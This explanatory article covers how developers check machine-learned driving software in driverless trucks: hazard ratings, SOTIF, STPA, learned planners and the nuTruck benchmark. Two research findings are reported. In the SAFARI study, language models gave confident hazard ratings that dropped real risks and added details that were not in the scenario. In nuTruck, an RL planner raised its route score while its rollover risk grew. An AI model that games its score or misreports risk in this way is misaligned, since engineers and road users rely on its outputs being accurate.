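# Checking machine-learned driving software in autonomous trucks before release

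## Driverless trucks and the software that makes their decisions

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes itself, with nobody aboard in charge of the driving. Engineers class such trucks as Level 4 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 system works only on certain roads and in certain conditions, but within those limits it does all the driving and must be able to stop the vehicle safely without human help. Much of the American work on long-haul driverless trucks takes place in Texas, where by late 2026 several developers were carrying paid freight, some of it with no driver.

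Before a truck runs without a driver, its developer has to judge how the software will behave in situations that nobody has listed in advance. Part of that software is trained on data, and engineers cannot read a trained model line by line like a program. Developers now use AI coding tools to write some of the ordinary code around it, which raises separate problems.

### From sensor data to the brakes

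A driverless truck in Texas changed lanes to give more room to a truck stopped on the shoulder, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper. This routine decision is a convenient example of how the software works. In its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the Pittsburgh developer Aurora Innovation describes most of the steps its own system takes to make such a decision.

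The software first receives data from the truck's sensors. Cameras supply colour and detail, such as lane markings and the state of a traffic light. Radar uses radio waves and is less affected by rain and fog. Lidar uses laser light to measure the distance to each point it hits. Aurora claims a range of more than 450 metres for its long-range lidar, which also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. At 65 mph a truck takes about 15 seconds to cover 450 metres, so on a clear day the stopped vehicle should appear in the data well before the truck has to respond.

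Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, such as a large vehicle stopped on the right shoulder. This software is nearly always machine-learned. Engineers train neural networks on many recordings in which people have labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and debris. A localisation component locates the truck precisely on a detailed stored map. Aurora's version combines several sources of information so that it can still estimate the truck's position if a sensor fails.

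Prediction software, which is also usually machine-learned, then estimates what everyone else will do over the next several seconds. A car coming up in the left lane may hold its speed, brake to make room or accelerate past. Someone may climb out of the stopped truck. The forecasts depend partly on what the autonomous truck does, because other drivers may react to its indicator. Some developers therefore handle prediction and planning together.

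The planner, the software that chooses the truck's next manoeuvre and path, compares options such as staying where it is, slowing down, edging over within the lane or changing lanes. The trucks in the Journal's report cannot sound their horns by themselves. Planners are commonly part learned and part hand-written. Aurora writes some traffic rules into its planner as invariants, which the chosen path must always satisfy, and within those rules the software learns from recordings of expert drivers. Such recordings contain few near-crashes, so the software learns little from them about how to handle one. Torc, a developer that belongs to Daimler Truck, relies more on reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Its head of AI says on a marketing page that this "achieves optimal outcomes", but the page gives no results to support the claim. The quality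 of what the software learns this way is limited by the quality of the score and the simulator.

Vehicle control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, usually with conventional equations of motion and little or no machine learning. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so a lane change is a long series of small decisions, and the truck can abandon it halfway if the car behind speeds up.

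### Modular and end-to-end designs

Software made of separate parts like these has a modular design. Each part passes its output to the next in a form that a person can inspect, such as a list of objects or a set of predicted paths. In an end-to-end design, developers train one network, or several networks together, to turn sensor data directly into a path or even into steering and braking commands.

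The choice between a modular and an end-to-end design affects how engineers can check the software. When a modular truck fails to move over for a stopped vehicle, they can replay the recording and see whether perception missed the vehicle or the planner misjudged the gap. However, a modular design can lose information between its parts. If perception passes on "stationary vehicle, right shoulder" but omits the open cab door, no later part can allow for the door. An end-to-end network can in principle use that detail, but when it fails a test, engineers have little indication of what to repair.

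In practice, these labels are imprecise. Torc describes its software as both "end-to-end learning" and modular on the same page. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer can train several modules jointly and still record what passes between them. An outsider learns more from asking which intermediate results the developer records and tests than from the name of the design.

### Learned behaviour and AI-written code

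"AI-made" driving software can mean either behaviour that a model has learned from data, as in the perception and planning steps above, or ordinary program code that a language model wrote and a human programmer could also have written. Torc's page covers both. The main text is about learned driving, while a footnote cites a McKinsey figure of a 44 percent productivity gain when software teams use generative AI with quality-assurance measures such as automated tests. That productivity figure has no bearing on how well a truck drives.

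A learned component is a very large set of numbers. If it fails to recognise a trailer lying on its side, no line of code is wrong, and no reviewer could have found the mistake by reading. Developers have to look for it by running the component on many examples and checking whether the training data includes any overturned trailers. The tests produce a success rate that covers only the kinds of case the developers thought to include.

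AI-written code is text that reviewers can read line by line. Suppose a language model writes a function that calculates how soon the truck will reach an obstacle, and the function mixes up feet and metres in one rarely used branch. A reviewer or an automated test can catch the error, and a developer can correct the exact line. Driving tests may well miss it, because the truck can drive thousands of miles without trouble before that branch runs. But code review cannot reveal what the driving model failed to learn, so developers need both kinds of check. A coding error can also affect what the model learns. If an AI-written script sorts or labels the training data, an error in the script can leave a gap in what the truck has learned.

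### The operational design domain

A Level 4 truck drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Aurora's ODD for 2025 covered public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, day and night, including highway work zones and light to medium rain. The truck normally cruises at 65 mph. Aurora began driverless runs under narrower conditions, with limits of 25 mph for sustained wind and 35 mph for gusts, and left bad weather for later in the year. Icy roads were outside the ODD, so Aurora did not send trucks out when roads were icy.

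Some of these boundaries are easy to enforce. Aurora's software rejects routes whose road types, speeds or traffic signals fall outside them. Weather limits are harder to enforce because the weather can change after the truck leaves the terminal. When visibility drops, the truck is supposed to slow down or pull off the road. In severe cases, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means being stopped out of traffic.

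A developer can reduce risk by improving the software or by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive, so a safety claim means little without knowing which ODD it covers. When the ODD expands, safety has to be assessed again. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that Aurora has used its safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, to validate night driving and then new routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo.

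### What a loaded trailer changes

Federal law generally limits a tractor-trailer on an interstate to 80,000 lb, roughly twenty times the weight of a family car. The most obvious effect of that weight is a longer stopping distance. The federal brake rule for commercial vehicles in service, 49 CFR 393.52, requires a small passenger vehicle on a car chassis to stop from 20 mph within 20 feet, and a tractor-trailer within 40 feet. These are minimum standards on a dry, level surface, and good brakes do better. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so stopping from 65 mph takes about ten times the distance needed from 20 mph. A truck may therefore be unable to stop in time if it first reacts to a hazard at a distance where a car still could.

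The trailer also pivots behind the tractor, cuts inside the tractor's path on turns, and can jackknife if the truck brakes hard while steering. A truck with a high load may tip over in a swerve that would be safe in a car. The planner therefore has fewer safe emergency maneuvers, and these vary with the trailer and its load. Aurora uses the same driving software to haul dry vans, refrigerated trailers and shipping containers.

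A truck needs more time and a bigger gap to change lanes, because a tractor-trailer about 70 feet long has to clear the traffic alongside. To change lanes for the vehicle on the shoulder, the truck has to start early, based on a forecast of where other cars will be several seconds later. Good long-range forecasts therefore matter more for a truck than for a robotaxi on a city street.

A tractor-trailer may also have fewer places to stop than a car. A car can often turn into a side street or a car park, but a truck on an interstate may have only the shoulder, if it is wide enough, and work zones sometimes have no shoulder. The stopped truck is then an obstacle itself, and a human driver would set out warning devices around it. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, granted a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use beacons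 on the cab in place of some of those devices. As Financial Express points out, the exemption covers only the warning devices and is not a general endorsement of driverless trucks.

Collision rates for robotaxis do not carry over to trucks, since the vehicles differ in weight and handling and mostly travel on different roads at different speeds. The methods used to test robotaxis apply to trucks fairly well.

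### Who was running trucks in late 2026

Aurora was the furthest along on interstates. It began driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 (the "last May" in Lockridge's July 2026 article). By July 2026 it had ten driverless routes across the southern United States. On 8 October it reported more than 500,000 driverless miles by its own count, up from nearly 440,000 at the end of June, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by the freight news site FreightWaves. Its newest trucks run without an observer, a person who rode in the earlier trucks but did not supervise the driving.

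Fleet figures are less settled. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Financial Express, reported that Aurora had 30 trucks and planned to have 200 by the end of 2026. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, from the magazine of an owner-operators' association that opposed the FMCSA exemption, covers the company's report of 28 October. Aurora had by then built more than 20 further trucks that were about to join the fleet, still expected to have 200 by year-end, and aimed to reach 20 new trucks a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would bring the fleet to about 130, so the target also required some 70 trucks from November's output or from faster assembly. That looks tight, since an investor commentary, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), reports that parts delays and quality checks had slowed production in the autumn.

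Kodiak has run trucks with nobody in the cab for longer, since December 2024. It runs them in the Permian Basin, an oil region, where it started on oilfield roads away from the interstates. When its highway route between Dallas and Laredo opened in September 2026, the trucks still had a safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel who supervises the system and can take over. The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* gives the end of 2026 as the company's target for driverless long-haul service.

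Waabi, a Toronto company, supplies the driving software for Volvo trucks. In October, Volvo (2026) announced customer freight between Dallas and Houston with "an observer in the driver's seat". On 2 December, Waabi added deliveries to a data-centre site in West Texas. BetaKit's *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* does not mention who rides in those trucks, so it is not evidence that they run driverless. Earlier in the year, Waabi had forecast deployment for early 2027. Plus said in Business News This Week's *PlusAI and T2 Partner on Autonomous Trucks in Japan* that, as of 3 December, it was hauling paid freight in Texas with a safety driver. Torc had trucks on highways and was working towards 2027. It is uncertain how far Bot Auto, a smaller developer in Houston, had got by then.

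Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. Texas offers a partial check because it requires autonomous vehicle operators to register. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) used the state's vehicle tracker to show that Tesla went from 42 registered vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November. Those are cars, and a registration does not show whether anyone sits in the cab or how far the vehicle has driven. Still, a count of registered trucks would be a better guide to fleet size than a forecast to shareholders.

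Developers check a truck's software before release in a rough order. They first work out what the truck could do wrong and in which conditions. They examine the learned components for gaps and review the ordinary code, including any written by AI tools. They set fixed limits on what the planner may do and design ways for the truck to stop safely when something fails. They test in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver. From the results they estimate how often the truck would still collide, and how severely. Finally they assemble the evidence into a safety case, and someone has to accept the remaining risk or hold the truck back. Teams rarely go through these steps only once, because unexpected events on the road lead them to reconsider what could go wrong.

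## Finding what could go wrong

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a truck could hurt someone. Engineers start it early because it determines what the software must be able to do and how much proof they will need. For example, a loaded truck might approach a stalled car at 65 mph at night. The car is unlit and mostly on the shoulder, but its left side sticks out into the truck's lane.

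The hazard in this case is that the truck fails to slow down or move over enough. Engineers describe hazards at the level of the whole vehicle because one collision can have many causes. Aurora looks for causes in the design, the limits of the system's performance, misuse and faults. No single method finds all of these, so developers usually combine several.

### Rating the hazard under ISO 26262

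ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with faults in hardware and software. Its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) begins with a list of the vehicle's functions and the ways each could malfunction. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies four guide words to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. Applied to braking for obstacles, they suggest that the truck could fail to brake for a stalled car, brake hard on a clear road, brake too gently, or keep releasing the brakes. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) quotes a review that criticises ISO 26262 for its "lack of guidance on hazard identification and elimination".

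Engineers then combine each hazard with a driving situation and rate the combination in three ways. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly prevent the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ASIL D has the strictest development requirements and ASIL A the lightest. Below A, the rating is QM, for quality management, and ordinary quality processes are enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that uses the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. An ASIL sets how carefully engineers must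 develop a function and is not an estimate of how often the truck will crash.

If a loaded truck hits an occupied car at 65 mph, the severity is S3. If nobody can prevent the collision, controllability is C3, and the result depends only on exposure. The exposure classes below are illustrative.

| Situation as the analyst writes it | Exposure | Total with S3 and C3 | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at highway speed in traffic | E4 | 10 | D |
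| Driving at highway speed on an unlit road at night | E3 | 9 | C |
| The same, with a stalled car partly in the lane | E2 | 8 | B |

The truck, the fault and the collision can be the same in all three rows, but the rating drops by two levels because the description is narrower. An analyst who added rain and a bend might reach E1 and ASIL A.

Some narrowing is reasonable. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) argues that the standard's own tables of situations can lead to exposure values that are too high. A fault that affects only the response to stalled cars will rarely matter. But a fault that stops the truck braking for a stalled car would probably also stop it braking for a traffic jam, which is far more common, so the broad description is the right one for that fault. As a safeguard, the standard requires engineers to give each hazard the worst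 ASIL they find in any situation, as NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, explains in a study of automated lane centring, but this fails if they leave the broad situation off the list.

Trucks also need their own exposure figures. A truck that runs around the clock spends much of its time in the dark, so E3 may be too low for the second row. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), a widely available guide to these ratings, covers only passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes, but the 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* added requirements for trucks, buses and trailers.

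Splitting a hazard into narrower cases is sound when a safety measure takes over the strict rating. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. The team first rated the danger of steering out of the hard shoulder as ASIL D. They then limited the steering angle so that the vehicle would drift out slowly enough for other drivers to react. The limiter inherited the D rating, and the requirement to stay on the shoulder fell to B. In the stalled-car table, by contrast, the D rating disappears without any new safety measure.

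### What an empty cab does to controllability

Controllability covers timely reactions by anyone involved, including people outside the vehicle. In an ordinary truck, the driver matters most. NHTSA's lane-centring study rated failing to steer enough to stay in the lane as ASIL B with an attentive driver and ASIL D with an inattentive one. For Level 4 and 5 vehicles, the analysts found no clear guidance in the standard and chose C3, the most cautious controllability rating.

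Other road users can sometimes make up for the missing driver. In the roadworks project, Stolte and colleagues rated obstacle detection only QM, because people could generally get out of the way of such a slow vehicle. This reasoning does not apply to a highway truck. At 65 mph the truck covers 29 metres every second, and someone sitting in the stalled car may have no time to get out, so C3 seems to be the only defensible rating.

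A safety driver might justify a lower rating during road tests. That rating no longer applies once the driver leaves the cab, so engineers have to repeat this part of the analysis before driverless operation. The change can be large. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant. One failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable for such an assistant because the driver corrects it, and a developer can demonstrate that rate on the road. Without a driver, the truck's own perception, planning and control have to prevent harm.

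### When nothing has broken

Under ISO 26262, engineers take the intended behaviour as given and look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues point out that if nobody specified that the vehicle must slow down on a damaged road, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction. Similarly, perception software that misses an unlit car may be running exactly as its engineers built it. NHTSA's lane-centring study explicitly excluded such perception failures.

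Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a limit of the system into dangerous behaviour. For the stalled car, these could include dark paint on a dark road, an unusual angle, spray from another truck, or the car being only partly in the lane. The software may handle each condition alone but fail when two occur together.

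SOTIF sorts scenarios into four areas. Aurora's example of a known safe scenario (Area 1) is a disabled vehicle on the shoulder, which its trucks meet every day. The stalled car looks similar, but it is partly in the lane and has no lights, so it needs its own evidence before anyone puts it in Area 1.

Known unsafe scenarios (Area 2) are ones the developer has identified but the system cannot handle. Aurora includes icy roads in this group. Unknown unsafe scenarios (Area 3) are the hardest because nobody has thought of them yet. In Aurora's example, a developer never considered that a truck might carry an oversized load, such as a wind-turbine blade, so the software fails to track it properly. Aurora says its own system has encountered such loads and can respond to them. A scenario is no longer unknown once someone can name it, and no developer can count the scenarios that remain in Area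 3.

There are also unknown safe scenarios (Area 4), which nobody planned for but the system would handle. Aurora's example is a helicopter landing on the highway. Aurora expects its software to track the helicopter as a generic object and drive around it, though this is a prediction and not a test result.

The aim is to move scenarios out of Area 3 by discovering them, and then out of Area 2 by dealing with them. Developers discover them through brainstorming, crash records, road and track tests, and simulation. The stalled car is a realistic example of a scenario they might find. Smith reports in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that Kodiak's automated search in simulation found a rare case in which the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on the company's industrial routes.

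Once engineers know that a scenario is unsafe, they can redesign the system, restrict the ODD or accept the risk. Aurora restricted the ODD for ice, which a dispatcher can check for before a truck leaves. Nobody can predict where a car will break down, however. The developer could keep the truck off the road at night, but it could still meet a broken-down car in daylight. The more obvious answer is to redesign the system so that it detects objects better at night, slows down when visibility is poor, or brakes earlier for objects it cannot identify. Some risk will remain, and engineers need to estimate how often the truck would still hit the car before they accept it.

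Werling and colleagues criticize the division between the two standards because it creates duplicate work and can leave gaps in responsibility, since a faulty cable and a weak detector can both make the truck miss the same car. They also find ISO 21448 vague on how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for each component. An outsider should therefore check that the fault analysis and the SOTIF analysis lead to one consistent set of requirements.

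### Unsafe commands from working parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that pass between parts of a system. Engineers first draw the control loops. In this example, the planner sends commands to vehicle control, and perception reports back on the truck's surroundings. They then ask when each command would be dangerous. NHTSA's study uses a set of guide words for this step, and the following table applies them to the stalled car.

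| Guide words | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner commands neither braking nor a lane change. |
| Provided in the wrong context | The planner commands a lane change while another car is beside the trailer. |
| Too late | The planner starts braking when the remaining distance is too short. |
| Too brief | The planner stops braking because the car vanishes from the object list for a moment. |
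| Too little or too much | The planner moves over too little to clear the car, or so sharply that a high load tips the truck. |

The next step is to explain how each unsafe command could arise, including cases where every part works as specified. Suppose the planner gives priority to changing lanes and predicts a gap in the left lane within two seconds. The gap closes, another seems about to open, and the planner waits again. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they use up the distance the truck needed for braking. A fault analysis would probably miss this, as would a test of perception alone, because perception reported the car correctly.

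STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. NHTSA's analysts found 48 unsafe control actions for a system that only keeps a vehicle in its lane, even after they used an algorithm to merge overlapping entries. STPA added little to the list of vehicle hazards. It found six, one more than a more traditional guide-word study, and the analysts later folded the extra one into an existing hazard. The main benefit of STPA in NHTSA's analysis was the detail it gave about when a command becomes dangerous.

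The software developer, the truck maker and their suppliers may also divide responsibility for a truck's control loops. If each company analyses only its own part, they could easily all miss the problem of the planner that keeps waiting. Nouri's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), written with support from Volvo Cars, adapts STPA to projects that several companies share.

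### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and SOTIF to machine learning. According to Werling and colleagues, the focus shifts from the program code to the data and tools used to produce the model. For the stalled car, engineers would check whether the training data contains enough unlit vehicles at night, at long range and at odd angles. They would also check the labels, because if people labelled every car with two wheels on the shoulder as "off the road", the model may have learned to ignore cars that are still partly in the road.

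The specification does not define how good the model has to be. It assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into an error rate for the learned component. Werling and colleagues say that the existing standards do not explain how to do this for Level 3 and above.

A simplified example illustrates one approach. A vehicle has three pedestrian sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the vehicle fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete system without examining its parts would take about 100,000 stops with no failures to support the same figure.

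The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which is doubtful for the stalled car. Heavy rain can impair both the camera and the lidar, and then two of the three sensors may miss the car together. Engineers therefore need to test for shared failures before they divide up the target this way.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

A full hazard analysis contains hundreds of similar entries, and engineers must review it whenever the software or the ODD changes. Some researchers therefore want language models to write the first draft. Nouri's thesis includes a prototype in which several language-model agents carry out a HARA, to speed up the safety work that each software update requires.

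In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine language models do this work. They collected 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, all concerning a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers had written the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed every case and agreed on about 90 percent of their judgements, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Each model received a scenario and three worked examples, and had to describe the hazard, identify who was at risk and assign the ratings. The researchers compared the results with the experts' versions on 1,000 test cases.

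The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but they were much worse at explaining how the scenario leads to harm. The best score for that was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate language model gave these scores, after the researchers had compared its judgements with engineers' judgements on 180 outputs. A draft may therefore get the chain of events wrong even if it seems plausible, as the paper describes the drafts.

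The ASIL ratings were also poor. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The program lowers its exposure rating by one step if visibility is poor, the same change that took the stalled car from ASIL D to C.

Most of the errors that Wu and colleagues examined by hand were of two kinds. First, models left out details that affect the danger, such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model omitted the distance and the slope, although the slope is also missing from the printed scenario, so the model may not have had that information. It also described the road as "straight", a detail found in neither the printed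 scenario nor the experts' text. Second, models misjudged controllability. One treated a collision as almost unavoidable although the car was already slowing and the pedestrian or cyclist was 33 metres away, which raised the rating from B to D.

A rating that is too high wastes effort, but one that is too low can remove a safety requirement. The models gave a QM rating to 14.9 percent of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. That share rose to 41.0 percent when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, so a reviewer should not take a longer explanation as a sign of a better rating.

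These results cover one type of malfunction, and none of the cases involved a driverless truck on a highway. Setting controllability to C3 for an empty cab would avoid one common error, but exposure would remain a problem, since no model scored above 0.318 on it. Wu and colleagues did not measure time saved. Any such measurement should include expert review, because an engineer who has to work out every rating again saves little more than typing time. Language models seem more useful for suggesting triggering conditions that a team has overlooked, since a suggestion may add a scenario to the tests and engineers can reject a bad one in a few minutes.

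### A requirement that engineers can test

The analysis should lead to testable requirements. One safety goal in the roadworks project was that the vehicle detects relevant obstacles and stops for them. Nobody can test that goal without knowing which obstacles, at what distance and in what conditions.

For the stalled car, the distance follows from the truck's brakes. The federal minimum for brakes, scaled up to 65 mph, comes to about 130 metres on a dry, level road. One second for the software and brakes to respond adds 29 metres. If a wet road or a downhill slope halves the braking force, the total rises to about 290 metres. A requirement might then read as follows, with the other values chosen for illustration:

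> At speeds up to 65 mph, at night, in all weather within the ODD and with any permitted load, the truck shall detect an unlit stationary car that extends 30 cm or more into the truck's lane from at least 300 metres away. It shall treat the lane as blocked until it establishes that the lane is clear. It shall either pass the car with at least 1 metre of clearance or stop at least 5 metres before it, without entering an occupied lane.

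The words "unlit" and "30 cm" come from the triggering conditions, and the ban on entering an occupied lane comes from the unsafe control actions. The rule about a blocked lane requires the truck to start slowing while still waiting for a gap. Aurora's claimed lidar range of more than 450 metres would leave some margin, but a sensor's maximum range does not show that the software will recognise a dark car at 300 metres.

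The requirement still lacks a permitted failure rate. Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system can always meet a similar requirement, to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. The permitted rate has to come from the estimate of collision risk for the whole truck.

Companies seldom publish their hazard analyses, as Stolte and colleagues note, so outsiders have few examples for comparison. One is a report in which NHTSA applied an early version of the SOTIF standard to lane changes and lane centring on a generic Level 3 highway system. A customer, insurer or regulator who can see a developer's analysis could start with the entry for a stalled vehicle. A low exposure rating with no data behind it is a bad sign, and so is the lack of a broader entry for obstacles in the lane. A controllability rating below C3 should come with an explanation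 of who would prevent the collision and how. If the only causes listed are broken parts, the developer has probably not done the SOTIF work. The reader should also check the revision history and be suspicious if a highway truck's analysis has not changed since the first draft, because the roadworks team needed several rounds to agree on an analysis for a vehicle that moves at 12 km/h.

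## Checking what the model has learned

A learned planner has no line of code that implements the requirement for the unlit car, so engineers have to judge the planner by what went into its training and how it behaves afterwards.

### How a planner learns from expert drivers

The simplest method is imitation. Engineers give a network many recorded situations and adjust it until its path lies close to the one an expert driver took. This can go wrong when experts make different choices. If half of them changed lanes for a stalled car and half slowed down behind it, a network that minimises its average error may choose a path between the two, straddling the lane line.

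Aurora's software instead generates many candidate paths and ranks them. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the ranking component learns from expert driving to give each path a reward, a number for how good it is. Training adjusts the rewards until the experts' own choices become as probable as possible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the maximum-entropy version, on which Aurora bases its ranking, a path's probability rises with the exponential of its reward:

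> P(path) = e^(reward of that path) ÷ sum of e^(reward) over all candidate paths

Here are some made-up rewards for the stalled car.

| Candidate path | Reward | e^reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 3 | 20.1 | 87.6% |
| Slow down behind the car | 1 | 2.7 | 11.8% |
| Carry on unchanged | −2 | 0.14 | 0.6% |

One extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The sum covers only the candidate paths, so if none leaves enough room for the car, the planner still picks the best of them.

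*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of path features, which might include clearance, braking and progress. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how training compares the features of the human paths with those of the paths the model scores highly. If experts leave 1.5 metres when passing stopped vehicles and the model's paths leave an average of 1 metre, training increases the weight on clearance.

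The recordings never fully determine the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same expert behaviour. If the experts always slowed down when they moved over for a stopped vehicle, the data cannot show whether slowing down or moving over mattered more. Two planners that behave identically on every recording may then behave differently the first time the left lane is full.

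Some situations are too rare to show up in recordings. Bagnell gives the example of wrong-way traffic on an interstate, where even an expert may respond badly because they have never encountered it. Aurora handles some of these cases with invariants. For others, people label simulated tests. In one kind of label, called a preference, a person marks the better of two paths, and training then raises that path's reward relative to the other's. These labels are easy to collect, but they record a judgment made at a screen about paths that nobody has driven.

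A planner trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, so it needs no expert, and in a simulator its mistakes hurt nobody. However, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the simulator takes the place of the training data. The simulator therefore has to reproduce the vehicle's real dynamics and cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

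### How learned planners fail

A planner trained on recordings of expert driving can drift into situations unlike those in its training data. Suppose a loaded truck ends up 30 cm too far to the right, with its trailer near the shoulder line. Experts rarely let this happen, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The planner's next path is slightly worse and takes the truck further from anything in the training data. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes how such errors compound until the vehicle crashes or leaves the road. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, names one remedy, a training method called DAgger, in which experts supply the right response for situations the model itself drove into.

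A planner can also rely on a misleading cue. For example, truck drivers set out warning triangles when they break down. If most stopped vehicles in the recordings have triangles behind them, the planner may learn to slow down for the triangles, and then fail to slow for a car without any. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that models trained by imitation can rely on the effects of braking, such as a brake-indicator light, instead of its causes. More recordings do not help if the cue appears in all of them. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the training to reduce reliance on such cues and reported a planner that copes better with biased data, though retraining is expensive.

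A model can have a low average error and still fail on rare events. If an unlit car partly in the lane appears in one recording out of 100,000, ignoring it adds almost nothing to the model's average error in training, but the truck may drive into the car.

Finally, the reward may favour the wrong behaviour. A truck trained on a score that rewards progress along the route but omits the risk of tipping over will learn to take bends too fast. Something similar happened in nuTruck, a simulated test of planners on heavy trucks.

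### nuTruck

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes nuTruck, a planning test built for trucks because most such tests use cars and ignore rollover. The researchers took real traffic scenes from nuPlan, a dataset recorded from passenger cars, and removed those in which a truck on the car's path would hit something. They then simulated an electric truck with three axles and six separately driven and steered wheels, in runs of up to 15 seconds.

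At every step, the simulation calculates the difference in load between the left and right wheels and divides it by the total load. This ratio is 0 when the truck sits evenly and 1 when all the weight is on one side. A ratio above 0.9 counts as a rollover. The researchers compared their truck model with TruckSim, a commercial simulator, on 124 clips. The average error in the ratio was only 0.005, but the comparison did not involve a real truck.

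Using a truck instead of a car lowered the score considerably, even without a learned planner. On collision-free paths, a simulated car scored 96.2 out of 100. The truck scored 77.6, or 65.8 after the researchers counted rollover risk. The next table gives some results for planners in traffic that reacts to the truck.

| Planner | Score without rollover | Score with rollover |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, hand-written rules | 63.3 | 41.8 |
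| Plan-R1, learned on cars | 71.8 | 7.3 |
| Plan-R1 with a controller that limits rollover | 69.7 | 44.8 |
| CaRL, learned on the simulated truck, rear wheels steer | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| CaRL, learned on the simulated truck, rear wheels locked | 81.7 | 61.6 |

Plan-R1 scores higher than the hand-written rules when rollover is not counted, but almost always fails when it is. A more careful controller recovers part of the loss, but it often cannot follow the planned path accurately. CaRL, which learns by reinforcement, does much better. The comparison between the learning methods is unfair, however, because CaRL trained on the simulated truck and Plan-R1 had no truck training. Of the two CaRL versions, the one with locked rear wheels has the higher ordinary score but the lower score when rollover is counted.

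CaRL's reward encouraged a comfortable ride but contained no explicit penalty for rollover. The planner completed steadily more of its routes as training continued, but late in training it also drove faster and its rollover risk rose. An engineer who tracked only route completion would have missed the increase in risk.

The simulated truck is 8 metres long, weighs about 10.5 tonnes (23,000 lb) and has no trailer. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh more than three times as much, and it can jackknife. The scores therefore do not predict how any truck in Texas would perform, but they are good evidence that a planner's results on cars do not carry over to trucks.

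### The training data and its labels

Checks on a learned planner start with a written specification of the data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses four properties to specify it. Relevance means that the data matches the real vehicle and roads, so a truck needs recordings from sensors mounted where its own will be. Accuracy is mostly about whether the labels are correct. Balance means that the data has enough examples of each kind of object, and completeness means that it covers the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), including combinations of them.

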